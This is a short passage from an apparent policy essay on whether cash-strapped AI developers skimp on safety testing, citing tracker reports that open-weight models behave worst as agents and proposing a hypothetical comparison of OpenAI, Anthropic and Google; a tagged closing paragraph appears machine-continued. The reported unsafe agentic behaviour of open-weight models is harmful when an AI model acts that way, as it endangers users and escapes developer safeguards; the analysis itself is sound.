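Poorer developers may also look less safe for reasons unrelated to financial pressure. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that models with downloadable weights behave worst when they work as agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes a similar point about a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Several developers with less money release their weights to win users, and they can't enforce safeguards on a model that people run on their own computers. A fair comparison would have to separate the effect of releasing weights from the effect of any cuts in testing.

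Studying more companies would help, but we could learn more from a severe shortage of money at one frontier developer. If OpenAI failed to raise money in 2027 and then shortened its tests, while Anthropic and Google faced the same rivals and laws but didn't shorten theirs, a lack of money would be the most likely cause.
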